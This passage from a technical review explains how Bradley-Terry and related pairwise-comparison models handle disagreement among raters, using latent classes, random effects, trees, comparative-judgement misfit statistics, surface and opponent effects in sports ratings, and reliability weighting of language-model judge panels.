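A single ranking with television at the top would suit the four classes that prefer it, which contain about 75% of respondents. For the rest, it would put a popular source above the academic ones they consider more important. People also vary within a class, and only 60% of respondents put television in their top two.

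The hidden classes accounted for much more of the variation than age and sex did. A model with age and sex but no classes had a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 18,100, while one with two classes and neither trait had a BIC of 12,650. A lower BIC indicates a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters. An analyst who checked only for differences by age and sex would have missed most of the disagreement.

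Some of the hidden variation was geographical. Italians were much more likely than others to belong to the class that preferred academic sources, and Austrians and Germans were much more likely to belong to the class that preferred television and radio. Francis and colleagues suggest that the quality of science television may vary between countries and that Italy has many excellent science magazines. The survey also sampled people in local clusters, which may have contributed to the classes.

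### Continuous variation

The random-effects approach gives every rater their own scores. In a version by the psychometrician Ulf Böckenholt, which Cattelan (2012) reviews in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, rater *s* picks option *i* over option *j* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{si}-u_{sj})}},\qquad u_{si}=\mu_i+\sum_p\beta_{ip}x_{sp}+U_{si}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the option's average score, the $x_{sp}$ are recorded traits of the rater, and $\beta_{ip}$ is the effect of trait *p* on the score of option *i*. The $U_{si}$ are the rater's remaining departures from the average, which follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Thurstonian models are similar but model the votes with the normal curve, usually with a separate random error for each pair.

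The covariances show whether people who like one option more than average also tend to like another. But votes identify only how the gaps between options vary across raters. Cattelan gives an example with three options. In one population, opinions of each option have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. In another, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some opinions are correlated. The gap between any two options has a variance of 2 in both populations, so their votes look the same. We can learn how much raters disagree about A compared with B, but not whether they disagree mainly about A or B.

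Cattelan fitted a Thurstonian model to a survey of 303 business students in Vienna, who compared six European universities as places to study abroad. Each student saw all 15 pairs, except for 91 who missed one by mistake. London had the highest average score, followed by Paris, Barcelona, St. Gallen, Milan and Stockholm. Students who liked Barcelona tended to like Milan, with a correlation of 0.72, and students who liked Paris tended to dislike St. Gallen, with a correlation of −0.50. Another solution fits equally well and gives correlations of 0.69 and −0.69 for these pairs. The correlation between Barcelona and London is slightly positive in the first solution and slightly negative in the second, so its sign isn't a reliable finding.

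Both solutions imply that about 59% of students preferred Paris to St. Gallen on balance. In both, differences between students account for about 94% of the variation in how they compared the two, and random error on that pair accounts for the rest. A student's votes on other pairs reveal these differences, even though nobody judged the same pair twice. As with rankings, though, a student's passing mood would count as a lasting preference. Cattelan presents the fit as an illustration and notes that a model does better if it lets students differ in how readily they declare a tie.

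The normal distribution also rules out some kinds of disagreement. It is symmetric, so whichever option most raters prefer must have the higher average score. The model therefore can't represent the earlier population where 70% of raters mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. It also can't produce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although a model with three latent classes easily can.

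Fitting is also difficult, because an exact fit to the university data requires 303 five-dimensional integrals, one for each student. Cattelan instead used a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of pairs of votes. In a simulation with 100 raters and four options, this method recovered the average scores well but overestimated some variances and covariances by up to 16% on average. An older shortcut overestimated them by up to 44%.

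### Trees that split raters by recorded traits

Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, look for disagreement that recorded traits can predict. A rater with traits *x* belongs to a group *g*(*x*) and picks option *i* over option *j* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(u_i^{(g(x))}-u_j^{(g(x))}\right)}} .$$

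The algorithm finds the groups in four steps.

1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the raters.
2. Test whether the scores are stable across each trait.
3. If they aren't, split the raters on the trait with the strongest evidence of instability, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat the process within each new group until no test is significant or a group is too small.

For a trait such as age, the test compares how often each rater chose each option with how often the model predicts they would. It then adds up the differences in order of the raters' age. If age doesn't matter, the running total for each option stays near zero, apart from random variation. If younger raters like an option more than older ones do, its total rises and then falls. The tests correct for the number of traits, because testing enough of them will turn up a difference by chance.

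In one application, 192 people compared portrait photos of the six finalists in a German television modelling contest, again with 15 pairs each. The tree first separated the 30 people over 52 from the rest. It then split the younger raters by whether they had watched the season regularly, and the non-viewers by sex. Regular viewers rated one finalist about twice as attractive as the actual winner, which no other group did. Strobl and colleagues suggest that viewers may have been responding to that finalist's personality, although the question was about the photos.

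They also applied the method to the Vienna survey and found five groups.

| Students | Number | Highest-scoring universities |
|---|---|---|
| Good Italian and Spanish | 8 | Barcelona, then London |
| Good Italian, poor Spanish | 41 | London, then Milan |
| Poor Italian, good French, studying commerce | 60 | Paris, then London |
| Poor Italian, good French, other subjects | 105 | London, then Paris |
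| Poor Italian and French | 89 | London, then Barcelona and St. Gallen |

The pooled ranking puts Milan fifth, although students with good Italian but poor Spanish rank it second. It also puts London above Paris, while the commerce students with good French prefer Paris to London. The group of eight is too small for a reliable ranking, but a separate model that Cattelan fitted supports the general pattern. In that model, knowing Italian, Spanish or French made students more favorable to the university in Milan, Barcelona or Paris respectively.

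Raters can disagree even when a tree has no splits. If the two camps in the coffee office had the same mix of ages and jobs, a tree that could split only on those traits would put everyone in one group. Cattelan expects latent classes to do better than trees when important traits are missing from the data.

### Examiners who depart from the consensus

Schools and exam researchers use pairwise votes to mark work that is hard to score with a checklist. In comparative judgement, as *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023) describes it, assessors repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into a scale. This assumes that the assessors share an idea of quality. To find those who don't seem to share it, organisers often calculate a misfit statistic called infit:

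$$\text{infit}=\frac{\sum (x-p)^2}{\sum p\,(1-p)} .$$

For each comparison, *x* is 1 if the assessor chose a given piece and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability, under the fitted scores, that the assessor would choose that piece. An assessor who follows the model has an infit of about 1. No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, treats a high infit as a sign that an assessor is inconsistent with the others. For assessors who make more than 20 decisions, its thresholds are 1.74 in primary schools and 1.29 in secondary schools.

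*Howzat?* (2024), a study of programming hints, points out that infit measures agreement with other judges, not the consistency of a judge's own decisions. Suppose one piece in every pair has an 80% chance of winning under the fitted scores. A judge who votes by coin toss has an expected infit of 2.1, and so does a judge with firm views who always agrees with the consensus on half of the pairs and always disagrees on the other half. Both would exceed the thresholds, so removing judges with high infit can discard consistent opinions as well as noise.

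Defenders of comparative judgement sometimes argue that it is valid because it relies on experts. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) call such rationales incomplete and inconsistent. According to a reply from researchers at Loughborough University, Kelly and colleagues see a tension between trusting experts' overall judgement and removing the experts who disagree. The Loughborough researchers largely accept that the method's validity needs empirical tests.

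One way to investigate misfit is to ask judges why they made their choices. In *Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing* (2019), most of the reasons judges gave related directly to the description of the skill they were assessing. The judges still differed in how they understood good writing, and the study also explored how misfitting judges' ideas diverged. A misfit can therefore reflect a different view of quality, so the statistic alone doesn't show that the judge was careless.

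In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) looked for types of assessor among 64 people who made 2,599 comparisons of students' argumentative essays, about 41 each. They fitted latent class models to the reasons assessors gave after each choice, and chose the model with four classes.

| Class | Assessors | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language-focused | 22 | Organisation and argument, with more attention to language |
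| Narrowly focused | 21 | Argument and organisation, and little else |
| Source-focused | 12 | Argument and organisation, with more attention to sources |
| Broadly focused | 9 | Many aspects, including layout and references |

The classes were unrelated to the assessors' experience or occupation and explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in whether an assessor mentioned a given aspect. Assessors in all four classes put most weight on argument and organisation. Lesterhuis and colleagues conclude that comparative judgement minimises differences between assessors.

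The evidence for that is indirect, because the classes were based on the reasons assessors gave, not their votes. Two assessors could both mention organisation and still prefer different essays. The study had too few votes to estimate separate essay scores for each class, so it is unclear whether the classes would rank the essays differently. The pooled scores were fairly reliable, at 0.73 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a stable pooled ranking doesn't prove that the assessors agree.

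### How many classes?

Adding a class always lets a model fit the data at least as well, so analysts need a reason to stop. The BIC is

$$-2\log L+k\log n,$$

where *L* is the likelihood, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the sample size. In the survey of Europeans, with age and sex included, it developed as follows.

| Classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
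| BIC | 18,100 | 11,060 | 9,428 | 9,252 | 9,187 | 9,170 | 9,182 | 9,212 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the second and third classes. Without age and sex, the best model in Francis and colleagues' results has seven classes, although they describe the BIC as still falling when they stopped at eight. The number of classes therefore depends partly on which traits the model includes. In Lesterhuis and colleagues' essay study, the BIC was still falling at eight classes, but they chose four because further classes brought smaller gains and four let them classify most assessors with confidence.

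One reason to doubt an exact number of classes is that a continuous spread of tastes can look like classes. In the EM example, two classes fitted the votes of 100 raters perfectly. A smooth spread of raters' chances of picking A, from 0 to 100% with most near the middle, can fit them equally well. A Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2 gives exactly the same counts of 20, 30, 30 and 20. A fourth vote from each rater would help very little, because the smooth spread predicts that 25.7% of raters would split their votes two and two, and the two classes predict 24.0%. By a rough calculation, it would take more than 3,000 raters to tell the two models apart.

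If tastes are continuous, larger samples tend to support more classes, because each added class lets the model fit the distribution of tastes more closely. Francis and colleagues accept that their six classes could be either real subpopulations or an approximation to a continuous distribution.

Using the wrong link function, the curve that converts score gaps to win rates, can also create spurious classes. We saw earlier that Thurstone's curve can cause a larger misfit in anonymous votes than two real classes do. Linked votes provide a partial check, because real classes make a rater's votes depend on each other. If all raters share the same scores and only the curve is wrong, one of a rater's votes doesn't help predict their others once we know the options' true win rates.

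Such dependence also doesn't prove that raters want different things, because some may be more careful than others. That could produce one class with a clear ranking and another with nearly equal scores. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) models this difference in sharpness separately from disagreement.

Class labels are arbitrary, so six classes can be labelled in 720 ways with the same likelihood. This is harmless in a single fit, but averaging several fits whose labels have switched would blend the classes. EM also treats its membership probabilities as known when it calculates standard errors, which makes them too small. When Francis and colleagues corrected for this, the standard errors for the effect of age on scientific magazines rose by about half.

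### What each approach needs and returns

The number of parameters below assumes fifty options, as on a chatbot leaderboard.

| | Latent classes | Continuous variation | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from each rater | Several linked votes | Several linked votes, preferably on many pairs | Recorded traits, and at least one vote |
| Returns | Class sizes, a ranking for each class, and each rater's membership probabilities | Average scores, and how tastes vary together | A ranking for each group of raters with given traits |
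| Parameters | 99 for two classes | 1,274 with unrestricted covariances | 49 for each group |
| Main risk | Treating a continuous spread as separate types | Assuming that tastes follow a symmetric distribution | Missing disagreement that the traits don't predict |

The studies here used six options, so 15 votes covered every pair. With fifty chatbots, nobody will judge every pair. Latent-class models can combine partial records from many raters, because each vote adds some information about the rater's class. A full covariance matrix is much harder to estimate, because the data must show how opinions on any two chatbots vary together. Analysts can reduce the number of parameters by assuming that a few underlying tastes drive all the scores, but the results then depend on that assumption.

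A tree is the only one of the three that could work with a single vote from each visitor, provided the site asked visitors a few questions about themselves. The site could also use the tree to choose a ranking for new visitors before they voted, whereas with latent classes it would need some of their votes first.

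## Sports ratings when strength depends on opponent or conditions

Sports ratings raise a similar problem, even though sports data have no raters. A tennis player may be strong on clay and ordinary on grass, and a baseball team may keep losing to a lower-rated rival. A single score averages over these differences, much as a chatbot's score averages over raters. But sports records usually include the conditions of each match, and the same opponents often meet many times, so statisticians can check whether a model with more than one number per player or team predicts results better than a single score does.

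### Surfaces and home grounds

Professional tennis players compete on hard, clay and grass courts. The ball bounces low and fast on grass, while clay slows it down and lengthens rallies, as *Bayesian isotonic logistic regression via constrained splines* (2019) explains. *Beyond Match Results* (2026) gives each player *i* an overall ability $u_i$, which changes from season to season, and an adjustment $d_{is}$ for each surface *s*:

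$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ on surface } s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_s\left[(u_i+d_{is})-(u_j+d_{js})\right]}} .$$

Each player's adjustments average zero over the three surfaces, so they measure specialisation rather than general quality. The positive number $a_s$ means that, for the same gap in ability, the stronger player's chance of winning can differ between surfaces.

Players have few matches on grass. Fitting a separate rating for each surface would be simpler, but a shared overall ability lets results on other surfaces inform the grass rating. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (Leonelli, 2026) applies a similar approach to 197,926 men's matches from 1968 to 2025. A win on clay raises a player's estimated strength on grass to the extent that the two surfaces share information. Only about a tenth of the variance in players' weekly changes in strength is specific to a surface.

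That tenth still helps prediction. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (Ingram, 2019) treats strength as a smooth function of time and surface, so a match is most informative about others that are close in date and on a similar court. On the 2018 men's season, this model had a lower log loss (average cross-entropy per match) than Elo, particularly when it included the surface. It rated Rafael Nadal 2061 on clay and 1932 on indoor hard courts. On the Elo scale, the clay-court Nadal would beat the indoor one about 68% of the time.

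A pooled rating depends on how often players meet on each surface. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) includes 144 matches between Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, of which 84 were on hard courts, 48 on clay and 12 on grass, so a pooled Elo rating favors hard-court strength. Suppose a player beats a rival 60% of the time on hard courts and 30% on clay. If they play two hard-court matches for every one on clay, the player wins half the matches and the two look equal, but the player's share falls to 45% if they play equally often on both surfaces.

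To account for home advantage, *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding a single constant γ to the home team's side of the score difference, or a separate $\gamma_i$ for each team. Both versions require a record of which team was at home.

### Strength that depends on the opponent

Some differences come from the pairing itself. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, Elo gives all three options the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. One way to represent such a cycle is to give each player two further numbers:

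$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-x_jy_i\right)}} .$$

Here *r* is an ordinary score. Loosely, *x* is a player's attack (the "blade") and *y* is their exposure to attack (the "chest"), so a player with a strong attack does better against an exposed opponent. If three players have equal *r* and their points (*x*, *y*) are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.6, each beats the next about 90% of the time.

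This is the simplest case of the blade-chest model from Chen and Joachims's *Modeling intransitivity in matchup and comparison data* (2016). The general version gives each player several blade and chest numbers. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), the model performs well when the count per player grows in proportion to the number of players. It is then hard to fit, and little is known about how many numbers to use.

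In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) arrive at the same form, which they call multidimensional Elo. They set each player's ordinary score to its average log-odds against all opponents, then use the extra numbers to approximate what remains. They tried it on eight Go programs, including seven versions of AlphaGo. Three of the eight form a cycle.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
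|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the likely winner wrong in two of these matches. Over all eight programs, log loss fell from 1.41 to 1.27. But log loss here measures fit to the recorded results, which tends to improve when a model has more parameters, and eight programs give only 28 pairwise win rates.

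Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that adding copies of an opponent that a program beats can inflate the program's Elo rating. They propose Nash averaging, which prevents redundant copies from affecting the scores by evaluating programs against an equilibrium mixture of opponents, like the maximal lotteries described earlier.

### Predictive gains in baseball, StarCraft and tennis

Spearing and colleagues add a separate adjustment for each pair of teams:

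$$P(i \text{ beats } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_k+\theta_{ik})}},\qquad \theta_{ki}=-\theta_{ik}.$$

With no limits on θ, this model has more unknowns than win rates, so it is not identified. Spearing and colleagues set the adjustment to zero for all pairs that include one chosen team, and sort the other pairs into a few levels. They also let teams share a skill level when the data do not separate them.

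They tested the model on American League baseball seasons from 2010 to 2018, fitting it to a random 70% of each season's games and predicting the other 30%. The table shows how far each model's log loss fell below 0.693, the log loss of a coin toss.

| Model | Average reduction | Range over seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 | 0.005 to 0.046 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 | 0.009 to 0.048 |
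| Majority vote | 0.022 | 0.009 to 0.051 |
| Pair-specific adjustments | 0.047 | 0.034 to 0.073 |

The new model's gain is 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry, but Bradley-Terry's gain is small. The new model predicts about as well as if every game had a known 65% favorite, compared with a 59% favorite for Bradley-Terry. Some of the gain may come from timing. Baseball teams usually play each other several days in a row, and a random split puts games from the same series into both the training and test data. A team's form that week could then look like a lasting advantage over that opponent.

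One of the largest adjustments in 2018 was for Baltimore against Tampa Bay. Baltimore was the weaker team overall but won 11 of the 19 games between them. Teams in the same division meet about 20 times a season and other pairs five to seven times, so these losses lowered Tampa Bay's Bradley-Terry score considerably. Tampa Bay moved from sixth to fifth once the model treated the losses as specific to Baltimore.

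*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) presents a newer method that estimates the whole table of win rates while limiting the table's complexity. In professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft II, it predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In men's tennis from 2000 to 2018, Bradley-Terry did slightly better, with 65.8% against 65.2%. Lee and Chen suggest this is because StarCraft players can choose among many kinds of combat unit, while tennis professionals have to be well-rounded, since opponents quickly exploit a weakness.

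They also report that 70% of StarCraft triples violate stochastic transitivity, which requires that anyone facing two opponents is more likely to beat the lower-ranked one. A triple can violate this condition without being a cycle. If win rates were independent random numbers, 75% of triples would violate it, but only 25% would be cycles. Only 1.9% of the pairs of players in the training data had played each other, so the 70% figure mostly describes the model's estimates for matches that never took place. The model's better predictions are stronger evidence against a single score than this figure is.

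### Wrong rankings without a cycle

A single score per player can give the wrong ranking even when the players have a clear order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a game in which player 1 has a slight edge over players 2 and 3, while player 2 has a large edge over player 3. Elo can then rate player 2 above player 1. The second coffee office is an example, with dark as player 1 and mild as player 2.

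Their remedy gives each player a strength *s* and a consistency *v*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v_iv_j(s_i-s_j)}} .$$

When all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favorite. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, player 1 is strong but inconsistent. The formula is the blade-chest form above without the ordinary scores, rewritten for games that have no cycles.

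In simulated games, Bertrand and colleagues hid the win rates for 20% of the pairs of players and predicted them. When a game was half Elo-like and half cyclic, Elo's typical error was 19 percentage points. Rating each player with one pair of numbers reduced the error only to 18 points, but using two pairs reduced it to 5. Their method also predicted results from real games better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in cyclic games such as Kuhn poker.

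They then fitted the formula to 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games. It recovered a fully transitive order among chess players who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among players who had played each other more than 200 times. The chess result covers only strong players who often met on one website, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of cycles in other human chess data.

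### A cycle made by consistent voters

Votes can form a cycle even if every rater ranks the options consistently. Suppose three equally large groups rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Raters then prefer A to B by 2 to 1 (the first and third groups), B to C by 2 to 1 (the first and second), and C to A by 2 to 1 (the second and third).

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score. If raters see A and B together twice as often as the other pairs, the fit puts A 23 Elo points above C and C 23 points above B, an order that two of the three majorities disagree with.

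The cycle rules out a single score but doesn't identify what caused the votes to cycle. Three groups of consistent voters would produce it. So would a population in which each person picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time, because each pairing brings out different qualities. Tennis records could show the same cycle if three players ranked A-B-C on clay, B-C-A on grass and C-A-B on hard courts, and the records omitted the surface.

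Linking each rater's votes would separate the first two explanations. If each rater judges all three pairs, consistent raters never vote in a circle, but a third of the second population will if each person's three votes are independent, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

Anonymous votes can sometimes rule out an explanation based on groups alone. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". If the same mix of such people votes on every pair, the three win rates add up to at most 200%. The limit also holds for mixtures of Bradley-Terry raters, because the model is equivalent to ranking the options by fluctuating values. The three-group cycle reaches exactly 200%. The Go cycle adds up to 70 + 100 + 60 = 230%, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it, and it must come from how the programs play against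 each other.

The absence of cycles is even less informative. If raters form two camps of unequal size and everyone follows their camp's ranking, the larger camp wins every contest, so no cycle can appear, however strongly the camps disagree. In tennis, for example, Lee and Chen's pooled results gave no reason to prefer a more complex model to Bradley-Terry, although Ingram's predictions improved when the model included the court surface.

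### From playing surfaces to raters

A leaderboard could adapt the tennis formula by replacing surfaces with groups of raters. Each chatbot would have an overall score and an adjustment for each group, so estimates for a group with few votes could draw on votes from the others. An answer's position on the screen could be treated like home advantage. Unlike the surface of a tennis match, a rater's group is usually unknown, so the leaderboard's operators would have to infer the groups from votes linked to the same rater, as in a latent-class model.

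The levels in the baseball model group pairs of teams, so they are not latent classes of raters. The majority vote model in the baseball table, from Makhijani and Ugander's *Parametric models for intransitivity in pairwise rankings* (2019), is closer to a model of rater classes. It gives each team several attributes, and the team that is ahead on most of them wins. If there are three attributes, we can think of them as three judges who all vote on every game. On a leaderboard, one judge would decide each contest alone, so a 2 to 1 split would give a 67% win rate instead of a certain win.

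Opponent-specific models could predict pooled votes better without information about raters, but they would describe the pairings rather than differences among raters. Producing a ranking from them also still requires choosing a rule. For example, Spearing and colleagues rank teams by their average predicted chance of beating each of the other teams, which is a Borda score with all opponents weighted equally.

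A condition left out of the model can also look like a special match-up. Spearing and colleagues left home advantage out of their fitted model, and warn that if one team had hosted most of its games against another, the estimate of θ would have included that advantage. Baseball schedules are balanced enough to limit this problem. After 2011, no team hosted more than 57% of its games against any opponent. A chatbot leaderboard has no schedule to balance which raters compare which pairs. If programmers mostly compare one pair of chatbots and essayists another, differences between the two groups will look like differences between the pairs. Lee and Chen suggest extending their model to include raters' characteristics, beginning with how reliable each rater is.

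## Multi-judge data and the difference between an unreliable rater and a dissenting one

When a dataset records who cast each vote, an analyst can estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the reliable ones. This is useful in crowdsourcing, where some paid workers click at random, and with panels of language models, which developers now often use instead of people to compare chatbot answers. The usual methods work well if all raters are trying to judge the same thing. If some raters want something different, the methods score them as unreliable.

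### A shared ranking and a sensitivity for each rater

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, set the chance that rater *k* picks option *i* over option *j* at

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}} .$$

All raters share the scores *s*, and $\gamma_k$ is rater *k*'s sensitivity to differences between them. If one option leads another by 1 logit, a rater with a sensitivity of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a rater with a sensitivity near zero votes almost at random. If every sensitivity is 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry model.

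The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to an option's score is

$$\sum_{\text{votes on } i}\gamma_k\,(y-P),$$

where *y* is 1 if option *i* won the vote and 0 if it lost. A rater's sensitivity multiplies the pull of each of their votes, so the fit nearly ignores a rater whose sensitivity is close to zero.

Doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities changes no win rate, so the analyst has to fix the scale. Reversing the sign of every score and every sensitivity also changes no win rate, so Xu and colleagues allow only positive sensitivities. They prove that unlimited votes then identify the scores and the sensitivities, unless all the options are equally good.

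Several similar models differ mainly in how they describe a bad rater. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduces Crowd-BT, in which a rater reports the Bradley-Terry outcome with probability η and the opposite outcome otherwise. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each rater a sensitivity that can be negative. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes BBQ, in which a rater judges properly with probability *q* and otherwise picks either item with equal probability. In the table, *p* is the ordinary Bradley-Terry win probability.

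| Model | Chance of picking *i* over *j* | Random voter | Rater who usually opposes the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | *ηp* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *p*) | *η* = ½ | *η* near 0, votes reversed |
| Jin and colleagues | Formula above, γ of either sign | γ = 0 | γ below 0, votes reversed |
| Xu and colleagues | Formula above, γ positive | γ near 0 | γ near 0, votes ignored |
| BBQ | *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2 | *q* = 0 | *q* near 0, votes ignored |

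BBQ's formula is the same as Crowd-BT's with *η* restricted to at least ½. In both, a careless rater makes mistakes even on easy pairs, whereas low sensitivity (γ) mostly affects close ones. A rater with γ = 0.5 and one with *q* = 0.5 both pick the better option about 62% of the time when it leads by 1 logit. When it leads by 4 logits, the first picks it 88% of the time and the second only 74%.

### Gains when some raters are careless

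Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on votes about 28 image compression methods. They resampled the raters at random 10,000 times and checked how often each model ranked the official competition leaderboard's top method first. A Bayesian Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights did so in 75% of resamples, and BBQ did so in 99%.

The gain came from the weaker raters. With raters who had passed checks of color vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, both models were right at least 98.9% of the time. With unscreened raters, BBQ raised that figure from 24% to 61%. The rest of the ranking hardly changed in the full dataset. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells evaluations of this kind and paid for the study.

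Xu and colleagues had 18 language models compare answers from 45 others. In one pool of eight raters, the estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. In that pool, weighting the raters raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference ranking came from their own weighted model, fitted to all the data, which gave the weighted fit an advantage.

Their comparison with human votes is a better test. Ten language models judged answers from Chatbot Arena conversations, and weighting raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues see as a correction. The evidence for that is thin, because GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21.

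*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes BT-σ, another Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter for each language model on a panel. BT-σ consistently outperformed averaging the raters on several text-evaluation benchmarks.

Weighting also has theoretical support. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that it gives more precise scores than equal weights when raters share a ranking and differ in reliability. In one of their examples, couriers disagree about how hard a delivery route is. The paper attributes such differences to expertise "rather than fundamental subjective preferences". That is plausible for couriers, and even more so for comparing the populations of countries, one of the tasks Jin and colleagues used. It is less plausible for people choosing between two chatbot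 answers.

### A minority treated as noise

In a noisier version of the second coffee office, 60 people score dark, mild and decaf at 1, 0 and −1 logits, and the other 40 score them at −1, 1 and 0. Everyone votes many times on every pair and follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the two groups are equally consistent. The table shows the best fit under three models, with the majority's sensitivity set to 1.

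| Model | Minority's sensitivity | Dark's lead over mild | Mild's lead over decaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | −30 Elo | 149 Elo |
| Sensitivity cannot be negative | 0 | 174 Elo | 174 Elo |
| Sensitivity can be negative | −0.74 | 244 Elo | 61 Elo |

With equal weights, mild comes first. It also has the highest average utility, at 0.4 logits against 0.2 for dark. If sensitivities cannot be negative, the fit reproduces the majority's scores and gives the minority a weight of zero, which treats 40 people with firm tastes as if they voted at random.

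Allowing negative sensitivities makes things worse for the minority, because each of its votes for mild over dark now counts in favor of dark. The reversal also distorts a comparison the groups agree on. Everyone prefers mild to decaf by one logit, but the fit reduces mild's lead to 61 Elo points and predicts that the minority picks decaf 56% of the time, when the true figure is 27%.

If the minority's scores were exactly the reverse of the majority's, at −1, 0 and 1, this model would fit the votes perfectly with a sensitivity of 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. Dark would lead mild by 174 Elo points, as if all 100 people agreed, whereas an equal-weights fit would give dark a lead of less than 30.

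The votes don't show which group is the contrary one. The model would fit equally well with all the signs reversed, making the 40 the reliable raters and the 60 their opponents. The usual choice assumes that most raters are right. Nonetheless, Jin and colleagues call raters with a negative sensitivity adversarial, and Chen and colleagues call those with η near zero "malicious or poorly informed". Xu and colleagues, by contrast, warn that sensitivity is relative to the ranking the model learned and doesn't measure objective correctness.

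### Consensus, sensitivity and residual disagreement

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (HJA) lets each rater have their own scores and splits them into parts:

$$S_{ki}=\gamma_k\,\mu_i+d_{ki}.$$

Here $S_{ki}$ is rater *k*'s score for option *i*, $\mu_i$ is the consensus score, $\gamma_k$ is the rater's sensitivity to the consensus, and $d_{ki}$ is the residual disagreement. Many combinations of $\mu_i$, $\gamma_k$ and $d_{ki}$ would give the same scores, so the method adds constraints.

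1. Each rater's scores add up to zero, as do the consensus scores.
2. Sensitivities average 1 over raters, and the residuals for each option average zero.
3. Each rater's residuals are orthogonal to the consensus: multiplying them by the consensus scores, option by option, and adding up gives zero.
4. A small number of patterns accounts for all the residuals. Each pattern is a set of option scores that different raters share to different degrees, positive or negative.

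The consensus is then the plain average of the raters' scores. A rater's sensitivity is $\sum_i S_{ki}\mu_i/\sum_i\mu_i^2$, and the residual is what remains. For the noisy coffee office, this gives the following numbers.

| | Sensitivity | Dark | Mild | Decaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Majority's residual | 1.43 | 0.71 | −0.57 | −0.14 |
| Minority's residual | 0.36 | −1.07 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

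Mild ranks first because the consensus is average utility in logits, which still assumes that all raters have the same noise scale. The minority's sensitivity is low, but we can tell from its large residuals that it has firm preferences of its own.

The split is unique, apart from the sign of each pattern, under three conditions: each rater's comparisons connect all the options, at least indirectly; the patterns differ in strength; and the average scores are not all zero, as they would be with two equally large camps of exact opposites. If exact opposites split 60 to 40, the consensus is a fifth of the majority's scores, the sensitivities are 5 and −5, and HJA's residuals are zero even though the camps disagree about everything. Much like the earlier models, the HJA paper describes raters with negative sensitivity as opposed to the consensus or possibly malicious.

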